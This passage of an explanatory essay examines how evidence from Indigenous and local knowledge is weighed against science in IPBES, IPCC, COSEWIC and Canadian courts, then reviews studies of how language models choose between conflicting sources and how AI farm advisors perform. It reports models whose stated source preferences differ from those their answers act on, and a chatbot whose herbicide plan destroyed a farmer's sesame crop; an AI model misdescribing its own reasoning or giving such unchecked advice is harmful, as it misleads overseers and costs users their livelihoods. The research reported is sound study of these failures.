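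Suppose none of this removes the contradiction. The hunters say there are more adult bears in the whole area than ten years ago, and the biologists say there are fewer. At least one group is wrong, and the multiple evidence base has no rule for deciding which. A follow-up study by Tengö and other researchers, described in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), found little guidance in the literature on handling such conflicts. It recommends giving people room to contest ideas and correcting imbalances of power. That may help the two groups find mistakes, but a fair discussion can still end in disagreement. *The use of multiple evidence base methods to enrich climate change research* (Heatta, Hausner and Utsi, 2025) reports that researchers have not yet agreed on how to carry out the approach or what effects its different forms have.

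According to an early proposal for IPBES, which Tengö and colleagues quote, different knowledge systems produce "equally valid evidence". This is a reasonable rule for deciding whom to consult, but it cannot be right as a rule for weighing evidence. It would give an elder's lifelong observations and a passing remark the same weight against the same survey, and it would give a survey that misses most declines the same weight as one that detects nearly all of them.

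A report can leave the contradiction standing, but officials still have to set a quota. Sometimes they can do so without deciding who is right. Suppose a needless cut in the quota would cost the community 2 units of harm, and failing to cut it during a decline would cost 6. The officials should cut the quota if the chance of a decline is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a needless cut ÷ (cost of a needless cut + cost of a missed decline)

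Here the threshold is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. If people who trust the survey put the chance of a decline at 80% and people who trust the hunters put it at 35%, both groups should support the cut. If the second group put it at 15%, the two groups would want different quotas, and the officials would have to decide how much weight to give each source. People could also dispute the size of the losses used to set the threshold, since the community bears one of them directly.

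### The IPCC and published literature

The IPCC's rules give priority to peer-reviewed scientific, technical and socio-economic literature if available, but allow other sources, such as reports from governments and research institutions, where they provide crucial information. In practice, an elder's observation usually reaches an IPCC report only after a researcher has published it. Readers can then look up the source, but the IPCC depends on how well the researcher understood the elder and may miss what no researcher has asked about.

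Use of Indigenous knowledge has varied within the IPCC. In the last full round of reports, the working group on impacts and adaptation dealt with it the most, and a team of Indigenous contributing authors wrote about Indigenous peoples for that group's chapter on North America. The current round, the seventh, has Indigenous lead authors on every report.

The February 2026 workshop was an attempt to make this more systematic. Its 43 participants, who included IPCC scientists and holders of Indigenous and local knowledge, agreed on many recommendations, including that the IPCC should accept evidence beyond scientific, technical and economic information, write guidelines on working with Indigenous and local knowledge, and have outsiders evaluate how it uses them. They also want the IPCC to state formally that every knowledge system, including mainstream science, has its own capacities and limitations.

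The workshop participants did not settle how to express confidence in Indigenous and local knowledge. IPCC authors rate confidence by the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, and IPBES authors do much the same. One group wanted to align Indigenous and local knowledge with this language. Some people in another group thought that trying to quantify uncertainty could force other kinds of knowledge into narrow, colonial categories. That worry is fair for a belief whose meaning depends on a ceremony or a language, but less convincing for a prediction that the ice will break up by May, because people who plan to travel on the ice need to know how often such predictions fail.

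Authors can act on some of the recommendations now, for example by inviting more contributing authors from Indigenous peoples and local communities, but member governments must agree to any change in the IPCC's mandate. IIED (2026), a briefing based on interviews with nine IPCC and IPBES authors, concludes that IPBES has built its approach into the institution while the IPCC still faces significant barriers. Chloé Duprat, a former intern with the IPCC's working group on physical science, asks what "engagement" can mean if it remains bound by the existing standards.

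Governments have also struggled to agree on more basic matters. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a budget or a timeline for the seventh round of reports. It was the sixth time in a row that governments had failed to agree on the timeline. On 4 December, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that countries had agreed on the 2027 budget, so work can continue, but had put off the timeline again.

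### COSEWIC and the polar bear

COSEWIC, Canada's committee on endangered wildlife, has to put each species it assesses into a category, so it has less freedom than IPBES to leave a disagreement open. The Species at Risk Act requires it to use the best available information, including scientific knowledge, community knowledge and what the law calls Aboriginal traditional knowledge.

A subcommittee that specialises in traditional knowledge first looks for relevant knowledge that people have already documented. If that leaves important gaps, the committee can arrange to gather more from knowledge holders, with their consent. The status report combines this material with surveys and other research. The subcommittee helps review the draft, and the full committee then discusses the species and votes on a category.

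The decision depends partly on numerical criteria. A species may qualify as threatened if the number of mature animals falls by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and as endangered if it falls by at least 50%. A statement like "There are fewer than when I was young" gives a direction and a rough period, but no percentage. Traditional knowledge may therefore be more useful for establishing where a species used to live, what threatens it, or whether the animals have died or only moved. The "special concern" category has no numerical cut-off and covers species that could become threatened or endangered because of their biology and the threats they face.

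The committee first put polar bears in that category in 1991 and confirmed it in 1999 and 2002. The federal government sent the 2002 assessment back after the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board objected that it had not properly considered Inuit knowledge. The committee reassessed the bears in 2008 and kept them in the same category, and the government added them to the legal list in 2011. That listing requires a management plan but does not ban hunting.

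When COSEWIC reassessed polar bears in 2018, Inuit and scientists disagreed about whether numbers were falling in three southern areas. The committee again classified the species as being of special concern. It named sea ice loss as the main threat, and acknowledged both the uncertainty about its effects and Inuit confidence that the bears would adapt.

The two kinds of evidence conflicted less over this decision than over the size of the hunt. Inuit reports were mostly about past and current bear numbers, while the committee also had to consider the next three generations, about 35 years. Bears could be numerous now and still decline as the ice melts. Inuit confidence that the bears will adapt is relevant to the future, but nobody in modern times has seen polar bears live through such a large loss of ice, so experience is a weaker guide to how they will adapt than to how many there are now.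 The models that project a decline face a similar problem.

It is hard to tell how much traditional knowledge affected the result. After the government sent the 2002 assessment back, the reasons and evidence changed but the category did not. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), relying mainly on projections of sea ice, estimated a chance of about 70% that the world's polar bear population would fall by more than 30% over three generations. It classed the species as vulnerable, roughly equivalent to Canada's "threatened". But its assessment covered the whole Arctic, and some of the ice most likely to last is in northern Canada, so Inuit knowledge may not explain why COSEWIC chose a different category. COSEWIC gives reasons for its decisions but does not state how much weight each source received, so a reader cannot work out what the result would have been with one source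 left out.

### Scoring each piece of evidence

Some conservation scientists do publish weights. In *Transforming Conservation* (2022), William Sutherland and colleagues recommend scoring each piece of evidence on three things. Information reliability is how far the evidence itself can be trusted, given how somebody obtained it. Source reliability is how trustworthy and well placed the person or organisation is. Relevance is how closely the evidence matches the place and the problem at hand. If each score runs from 0 to 5, multiplying the three gives a weight between 0 and 125:

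weight = information reliability × source reliability × relevance

Suppose a reserve manager wants to know whether mowing a meadow later in summer will help corncrakes, birds that nest in long grass. A neighbouring farmer says that more corncrakes have called since he started mowing late. A trial on 30 meadows in another country found no benefit. The manager might score them like this:

| Evidence | Information reliability | Source reliability | Relevance | Weight |
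|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's report of a benefit | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Distant trial that found no benefit | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The farmer watches his land closely, but he has no unmown field for comparison, and corncrakes may have had a few good years everywhere. The trial had a proper comparison, but its meadows were drier and the birds there nested earlier. The two weights balance, so together the sources shouldn't change the manager's view much. If the manager learned that the foreign birds nest at the same time as the local ones, the trial's relevance might rise to 3 and its weight to 60.

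Alec Christie and colleagues develop the idea further in *Assessing diverse evidence to improve conservation decision-making* (2023). They picture the evidence for and against an assumption on the two sides of a balance, and consider how strongly each piece supports or opposes it. They recommend that people from different groups contribute and assess the evidence, so that scientists are not the only ones who decide what counts as reliable.

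The scores make a judgement easy to inspect. A farmer who thinks the manager has underrated him can point to the 2 and explain that he also counted birds on a neighbour's early-mown field. But the resulting weights are imprecise. If one assessor gives a report 3 on every scale and another gives it 4, the weights are 27 and 64, so a difference of one point per scale more than doubles the weight. Assessors could reduce this problem by scoring separately and then discussing their largest differences.

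A weight is also not a likelihood ratio. The trial's information reliability would presumably be 5 whether or not it found a benefit, but a trial that can detect only large effects provides much stronger evidence when it finds a benefit than when it does not. Adding weights can also count the same observation more than once. If nine neighbours repeat the farmer's story and each gets a weight of 40, the local side of the balance rises to 400 without any new observation. Assessors have to group reports that share an origin before adding their weights.

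### Oral history in Canadian courts

Judges face a related problem when Indigenous peoples claim rights that depend on events before local written records began. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. They relied partly on formal oral histories, which the Gitksan call *adaawk* and the Wet'suwet'en call *kungax*. The trial judge heard these histories but gave them no independent weight as evidence of the past.

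The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was a mistake. Courts must adapt the rules of evidence so that oral histories can stand "on an equal footing" with the historical documents that judges are used to. If judges discounted oral histories merely because they are oral, peoples without written records could hardly ever prove a claim. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial without finding that these particular histories were accurate, and that trial never took place.

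*Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001) showed the limits of the rule. Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk grand chief from Akwesasne, had brought goods across the St Lawrence River from the United States and refused to pay duty on them. He argued that his people had a right to trade across the river because they had done so before Europeans arrived. The Supreme Court said that oral history is admissible if it is useful and reasonably reliable, and that judges should not undervalue it or strain it to prove more than it reasonably can. Mitchell lost because there was very little evidence of any kind that the Mohawk had traded across the river before Europeans arrived.

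The trial judge in *Delgamuukw* in effect gave oral histories a likelihood ratio of 1 before considering how reliable they were. The Supreme Court ruled that judges could not do this, and in *Mitchell* it also declined to set a high ratio in advance. A judge has to estimate the ratio for each piece of evidence, as with documents, which can also be mistaken or biased.

In a later case about Tsilhqot'in land in British Columbia, the trial judge, David Vickers, asked in 2004 for information about each oral history before hearing it, including who had told it to the witness, whether that person had seen the events, and how the community kept such accounts accurate. These questions could be a starting point, and the last can matter a great deal. The Gitksan recite their histories at feasts, where others who know them can object to changes. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each retelling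 intact, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten retellings. If listeners catch enough mistakes to raise the chance per retelling to 99%, the chance of surviving ten rises to about 90%.

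## Experiments on how language models choose between sources

A language model in training gets only text. It can't ask who passed on a story and how the community kept it accurate, as a judge can ask a witness, and much of what people know from experience has never been written down. When a user asks a question, the model may also get documents that disagree. Researchers have studied what the training text leaves out and tested which document a model follows.

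### What the training text leaves out

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list the share of its pages in each of 30 languages, including these:

| Language | Speakers | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | Over 1,500 million | 41.06% |
| Spanish | 560 million | 4.66% |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% |
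| Icelandic | 0.37 million | 0.038% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | Under 1 million | 0.001% |
| Fijian | 0.35 million | 0.0001% |

Icelandic has about 13 times as many pages as Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, although Kinyarwanda has about 35 times as many speakers. The software that identifies languages probably undercounts some that don't use the Latin alphabet, but Icelandic and Kinyarwanda both use it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges the bias towards English and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites.

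The imbalance affects how well models understand people. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into other languages and back again. Translation quality closely followed each language's share of the web, though newer models are narrowing the gap. If a farmer describes the elders' signs in Quechua, an advisor may misunderstand them before weighing them.

A language's share of web pages can understate how much of its speakers' knowledge is online, because other languages may record it, as when English and Spanish articles describe how Quechua farmers use the Pleiades. But knowledge that few people share is less likely to reach the web in any language. Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* describes a study of 3,597 medicinal plant species and 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia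 and New Guinea. Of the 12,495 medicinal uses in the study, more than 75% were known in only one language.

The true figure may be lower, because fieldworkers never record everything a community knows. Suppose every use were known in two languages, and fieldworkers independently recorded half of what each group knew. They would record a quarter of the uses in both languages and half in only one. Two thirds of the recorded uses would then look unique, although none was. The researchers could also only count uses that somebody had written down, so some of them may have appeared in a model's training data, perhaps once. Other uses may disappear before anyone records them. Researchers at the University of Zurich expect the loss of species and languages to reduce the Amazon's biocultural heritage, which includes knowledge of useful plants, by 26% by 2060–2080.

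### When silence is evidence

When an advisor finds nothing about a local practice, that is weak evidence that the practice doesn't work, as is the lack of a trial, if people probably wouldn't have written about the practice even if it worked. Suppose a village treats sick goats with a particular leaf, and the chance that the advisor's training text mentions the treatment is 10% if it works and 5% if it doesn't. Finding no mention would then lower a 50% chance that the treatment works only to 49%.

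The absence of a claim from the text would be much stronger evidence against it if the claim were about a common painkiller. If aspirin cured baldness, there would be perhaps a 99% chance that the text mentioned it, since millions of people have taken aspirin and many of them would have noticed. If aspirin doesn't cure baldness, there might still be a 20% chance that the claim appears somewhere. The likelihood ratio for the claim's absence is then 0.01 ÷ 0.80, which would lower a 50% chance that aspirin cures baldness to about 1%.

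A model can also fail to reproduce something from its training text, particularly if it appeared there only once. So an advisor that says "I know of no evidence for this" gives the owner of the goats very little information, and it should say so.

### Invented facts from invented sources

When documents disagree, a model's answer could depend on the facts it already knows, on the writing or on the name of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the source. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

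The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a budget, to something equally plausible, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They gave the model both versions as plain tables, each with a source, and required it to choose answer A or answer B.

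The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies such as a town's civil registry, newspapers with names like "The [town] Herald", ordinary people such as Matthew Chen, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. With real names, the model's choices would have been influenced by what it had learned about outlets such as the New York Times or the BBC.

A model assigns a probability to each answer, so the researchers could measure how much the sources changed it:

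preference for a source = chance of its answer with the sources named − chance of the same answer without them

A model's "preference" for a source here means only the shift in an answer's probability when sources are added. If a model gives answer A a 55% chance without sources, and a 70% chance when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes the model's existing tendency to choose A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position.

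All 13 models preferred an answer with a source to one without. Across the models, government ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, with little difference between named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. Most slightly favoured people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question.

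This ranking is sensible for many of the questions, since a civil registry is a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous user. But the facts were equally plausible and the models had no other evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a model would still follow the registry when the user had better evidence. The experiment also didn't include an elder, hunter or healer as a source. Models might treat an elder like any other named person, or might trust the elder more because the question is about a place the elder knows. They might also trust the elder's words more if a government report quoted them.

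The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which a careful reader would often have chosen because nothing in the tables favoured either answer. Only one model gave this option more than half of the probability when the sources were unnamed.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues then put one government source against social media sources in three ways. They measured how far the models' preferences moved, on average, from the original comparison:

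| What the social media side contained | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table that named both users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer when it appeared in two identical tables, even when both tables came from the same user. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government's answer. So the models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to the number of people behind it.

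Under Bayes' rule, a person who repeats a claim adds no evidence, while a second, independent witness does, whether or not the two are listed in one table. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, wrongly treats repetition as evidence. If it would otherwise give each answer a 50% chance, naming the sources raises the chance of the government's answer to 53%, and repeating the user's table then lowers it to about 20%. The repetition multiplies the odds of the user's answer by about 4.5, when it should leave them unchanged.

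The mistake could work for or against local knowledge. A search might return five copies of a ministry's bulletin and one interview with a herder, or five blogs that repeat one elder's remark and one good survey. Software can delete exact copies but has more trouble recognising paraphrases.

Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B and trained it to respond to a conflict with a repeated table as the original model responded to the same conflict without repetition. The training examples involved only newspapers and people, and the tests involved governments and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training gave these results:

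| Gemma-3-4B, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift from repeating the table without a source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift from repeating the user's table | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by nearly 80%, and the government's answer would now stay slightly ahead of a repeated social media post. However, the method teaches the model to keep its original ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is good. The researchers tried it on only one small model.

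All 13 models are also fairly old by late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. A newer model that reasons might detect that two tables are identical. The experiment used English text with American names and newspaper titles, so models might rank sources differently in another language.

### Familiar names and better answers

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models were asked to choose the better of two texts with the same content but different sources. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources.

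The models' preferences depended partly on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. This is encouraging, because an advisor should trust a source on some questions and not on others. The result does not show that models make the same distinction for people who are not well known, such as a hunter who knows where the caribou are but not how many there are.

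Khan and colleagues also used real news stories about 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source for every event. When they swapped the source labels between articles, the models' choices changed noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the bias and sometimes strengthened it.

More recent models behave similarly when they run their own searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on searches for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of items that met the same requirements, except that one item met an extra one, and counted only the pairs from which the model chose exactly one item. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it avoided,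 the median model chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sources were swapped.

The items could have differed in other ways, so the researchers also swapped the source labels on pairs that met the same requirements. Models chose research papers 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a favoured label than under a disfavoured one, so the source's name itself affected their choices.

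Song and colleagues showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time, even though the new products were equally good. When the shop supplied the better product in half of the training pairs, they chose it about half the time.

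A developer could create a similar bias by accident. If the research paper gives a better answer than the farmer in most training examples, the model may learn to pick the paper regardless of what the answers contain. Adding examples in which the farmer is right would weaken that habit, but they shouldn't necessarily make up half the total. If papers are right more often on some kind of question, the model can reasonably favour them when nothing else distinguishes the answers. Favouring them does harm when there is better evidence for the farmer's answer.

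Missing information strengthens the bias. Models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap, although they had not seen the price. When the researchers added the same price to both products, models chose the favoured shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often. Adding detail to local reports might help in a similar way. If a report says only that a herder thinks the spring is drying up, a model has to guess how much herders know about springs. It would have less to guess if the report added that the herder has watered animals there every week for twenty years and that the spring ran dry in three of the last four summers.

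### Why scientific references did not persuade models

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of conflicting web passages on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then changed the passages and recorded which side the models took.

Adding scientific references to a passage or making it sound more confident had no effect or slightly reduced its chance of persuading the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question made it substantially more persuasive. The models were therefore not simply favoring anything that looked scientific.

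The findings can both be true. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models had to judge mainly by the text. The models in the later experiments also saw who had supplied the text. A model could respond strongly to a government's name and hardly at all to a list of references.

The effect of the opening line is a problem for farmers because a passage can match the words of a question without applying to the farmer's land. A web page headed "When should I plant maize?" may describe another climate, while a local account of the farmer's own valley may never use those words. An advisor needs to check whether a source fits the farmer's location, soil and season.

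Developers can't reliably discover these habits by asking a model which sources it trusts. Schuster and colleagues examined 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources, comparing which source the model said was more credible with which it favoured in its answers. In 38 of them, the model stated a clear preference for one source but clearly favoured the other in its answers. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and actual preferences often differed. Developers therefore have to test an advisor on real conflicts between sources, preferably ones with known answers.

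### What ChatGPT said about restoring ecosystems

None of these experiments tested how models treat Indigenous or local knowledge. The closest evidence comes from early studies of ChatGPT. In one, Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about restoring damaged ecosystems, 1,000 times each. They published the study in 2024, and CSIRO described it in *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*.

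More than two thirds of the answers relied on male academics at universities in the United States. Evidence from low- and lower-middle-income countries made up 7% of the answers, and Indigenous and community experience made up 2%. Asking each of the 30 questions 1,000 times made these shares precise for those questions, but other questions might have produced different shares.

A follow-up study put 20 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, again 1,000 times each. GPT-4's answers included 33 countries that the older model's had not, but high- and upper-middle-income countries accounted for at least 88% of each model's mentions. About 10% of the organisations that GPT-4 mentioned were Indigenous, slightly more than before. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 2%, which measured restoration experience.

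These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than three years old and answered from their training alone, while many AI advisors now search for documents before answering.

The right share is also hard to determine. The World Bank estimates that Indigenous people are about 6% of the world's population, and Stephen Garnett and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Indigenous peoples manage or have tenure rights over more than a quarter of the world's land. Neither figure shows how often Indigenous experience would best answer a question, though either could suggest that 2% is too low. Someone restoring a desert that Martu people have burned and hunted over for generations may need their knowledge for most of the answer, while someone choosing a filter for polluted groundwater may not need it at all.

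Suppose local experience would improve an advisor's answers to five questions out of 100. The advisor would use local experience in 5% of its answers whether it gave good advice by using it for those five questions or bad advice by using it for five others. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the advice was correct than by measuring that percentage.

One other result from the study does suggest that ChatGPT gave bad advice. Trees made up almost 92% of the plants it mentioned, and its answers mostly neglected grasslands, savannahs and drylands. Urzedo warned that planting trees where forest does not belong can degrade soil and make water scarcer. Either a herder who knows that a plain has always been grassland or a grassland ecologist could correct that mistake.

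### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that rare knowledge could become rarer if many people rely on advisors that favour common answers. Language models tend to give typical answers quickly and at little expense, so people may stop looking for unusual knowledge that takes more time or money to find. Their writing then reflects the narrower answers, and developers train later models on that writing.

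Suppose 5% of the texts about a crop describe a local planting method, but a model mentions it only half as often as its training text does. If all later text came from such models, the share would fall to 2.5% after one round of training and to about 0.2% after five, even if the method worked well.

Peterson explored the idea with a simulation in which people could learn from the full range of knowledge or, at a discount, from an AI that left out the extremes. In the default version, a 20% discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. The simulation shows that this can happen, but the size of the effect depends on Peterson's assumptions. The damage is smaller if people recognise the value of rare knowledge and seek it out.

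For *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics connected with 12 countries, using 200 different wordings. To measure the diversity of the answers, they split them into separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, and larger models tended to produce a narrower range than smaller ones. Claims about particular countries matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition.

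This supports the first step of Peterson's argument, that models give narrower answers than other sources, but it does not show that knowledge is collapsing. Newer models tended to give more varied answers than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if a collapse were continuing. Retrieval-augmented generation also increased diversity, though by different amounts for different countries. The study measured what models wrote, so it can't show whether people who use them know less than before.

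Less variety is sometimes better. If a web search on malaria turned up ten remedies and only two worked, an advisor that named just those two would be more useful than the search. Losing variety matters when the missing claims are true, or when people need them to find out what is true.

Different advisors may also leave out the same things. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. So a farmer who gets the same planting date from three advisors may have little more evidence than after asking one.

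## AI advisors in use on farms and in conservation

Many farmers get planting dates and pesticide advice from AI advisors, sometimes by ordinary phone call. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, developed with Gates Foundation funding. Farmers in both countries can also get advice in person from extension officers, but India has fewer than one officer for every 750 farmers and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. An officer who made four visits a day could see each farmer about once a year.

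### From a phone call to an answer

Suppose a bean grower in Embu County, Kenya, calls one of the services because the rains are late, and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech-recognition software transcribes the question, and a translation model translates it into English. Another program classifies it as a question about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast. A language model receives the question, the forecast and relevant passages from documents such as a planting calendar, and writes an answer. Software then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, 5 to 8 seconds after she asked. Some services also look up soil maps and market prices.

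A mistake at any step can spoil the answer. One system transcribed a Hindi word for "mushroom" as a word for "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong thing. Other systems translated a word for rice as "money". If five steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five will work in only 77% of calls.

Smaller languages are harder for AI advisors to support. Digital Green, a nonprofit that runs one of the five services, and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build a speech recogniser for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. The recogniser was the best available at the time, but the results were much poorer once the team combined it with translation.

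The document collections range from a few dozen to more than 100 sources, often manuals and guidelines from research institutes, government agencies and international organisations. Qualified staff have to check that each document is correct, relevant and up to date, and Collis and colleagues found that this work never ended. Most of the good material exists only in English, and some of it omits important crops or gives advice too general for a given region.

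The bean grower may know that one corner of her field dries out first, or that her neighbours plant when a certain tree flowers. The service can use this only if she mentions it.

### What 800 farmers thought

The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers about the services. It asked how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculated a net promoter score:

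net promoter score = % who answer 9 or 10 − % who answer 6 or less

The services averaged 60, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide, 40 for those in Bihar and 26 for those in Kenya. Women gave higher scores than men. But 33% of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. About 30% of the farmers surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification, so the services might score lower among typical smallholders.

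Satisfaction does not show whether the advice was correct or whether farmers who followed it harvested more. Farmers can be pleased with a prompt, polite answer that makes no difference to the crop, or dissatisfied with correct advice that they can't use. Half of those who had not acted on the information said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies.

Collis and colleagues also tested accuracy by having agronomists in Kenya and India prepare 114 questions with reference answers and rate the responses of several language models. The agronomists gave all the models high marks, with no statistically significant differences. This suggests progress since 2023, when Tzachor and colleagues found serious inaccuracies in ChatGPT's answers to African farmers, as the blog UC Weed Science recounts. But the agronomists had trouble writing questions with a single correct answer, because the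 right advice often depends on details the farmer knows but the model lacks, such as what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser it has already had, and what the farmer can afford.

### Where local practice drops out

Suppose the bean grower's neighbours mix ash into their stored beans to keep weevils out. If no manual describes this, staff assembling the document collection will leave it out before anyone has asked whether it works. The model's training data may mention ash, but developers use a vetted collection largely to control what the advice is based on. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) points out that advisors of this kind can't reason about situations their documents don't cover.

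A leader of a chatbot project that serves more than 8 million farmers in four countries acknowledged that the chatbot omits many local practices that might be effective, according to *Holes in the web* (Aeon, 2025) by Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies AI at Cornell University. The chatbot relies mostly on advice from governments and international development organisations, which in turn tend to rely on published research. Research-backed advice isn't always right, but an organisation can defend having given it if something goes wrong.

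This gives the organisation a reason to prefer worse advice. Suppose a local practice succeeds on 80% of farms and the published alternative on 60%. If the organisation gets five times as much blame when the local practice fails, it will expect less blame overall from recommending the published one, even though more farmers will lose their crops.

A better reason for caution is that the organisation doesn't know whether the local practice succeeds 80% of the time. An elder's bad advice might harm one village, but if one in a hundred of the chatbot's users followed the same advice, it would reach 80,000 farms, many of them far from where people developed the practice.

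Testing local practices would help, but funding is hard to get. Perumal Vivekanandan, who founded the Indian nonprofit SEVA in 1992, has gone from village to village documenting more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal husbandry. He told Dennison that funders often refuse support because they question whether the knowledge is scientific. Universities and research institutes see little incentive to test it, and some have suggested that SEVA pay for the studies itself. SEVA cannot afford the tests without outside support, which is hard to get while the practices remain untested. If each test cost $2,000, an invented and probably low figure, testing the whole collection would cost over $17 million.

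Some conservation knowledge is missing simply because nobody has written it down. In Bengaluru, a community called the Neeruganti once managed a chain of connected lakes, clearing silt, sharing out water and advising farmers on which crops suited the year's rain. The city later turned to distant dams and boreholes, and built over some of the lakes. A social worker told Dennison that projects to restore the remaining lakes often consult Neeruganti elders, who pass on what they know by word of mouth in their own language.

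### A tumour that disappeared

Dennison also describes a local remedy that seemed to work. Doctors found a tumour on his father's tongue that showed signs of being malignant and recommended surgery. Dennison and his sister, who is a doctor, persuaded their father to agree, but he avoided the operation and secretly took a herbal preparation from Siddha medicine, a tradition of southern India. After several months the tumour had gone. Dennison says he does not know whether the herbs worked and still finds it hard to believe that they did.

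His doubt is reasonable. "Signs of being malignant" is not a confirmed diagnosis, and some harmless growths clear up without treatment. Suppose the tumour had an 80% chance of disappearing if the herbs could cure it and a 10% chance otherwise, mainly because it might have been harmless, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If one herbal preparation in 1,000 can cure such a tumour, the father's recovery raises the chance that this one can do so from 0.1% to about 0.8%. People are also more likely to tell a story like this when the patient recovers.

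The recovery could still justify studying the preparation, but it would be a poor reason for an advisor to tell another patient to skip surgery, because untreated tongue cancer is often fatal and delay can make it harder to treat.

### The sesame field in Anhui

Relying on an AI advisor without checking its advice can also cause serious losses. On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in China's Anhui province, asked a chatbot how to use a drone to kill the weeds and insects in a sesame field. The chatbot gave Wu a plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu sprayed the mixture over the whole field, and by the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Wu lost about 10 hectares (25 acres) of seedlings, worth an estimated 150,000 yuan, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026).

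The herbicides were haloxyfop, which kills grasses, and fomesafen, which kills broadleaf weeds. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant. A pesticide shop near Wu's farm told a reporter for 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) that fomesafen is for soya fields and must not be used on sesame. Farm technicians added that growers of some other crops can use it, but only if they aim it at the weeds. Using the two herbicides together makes sense for soya, so the chatbot may have adapted advice about soya, though nobody has traced the source.

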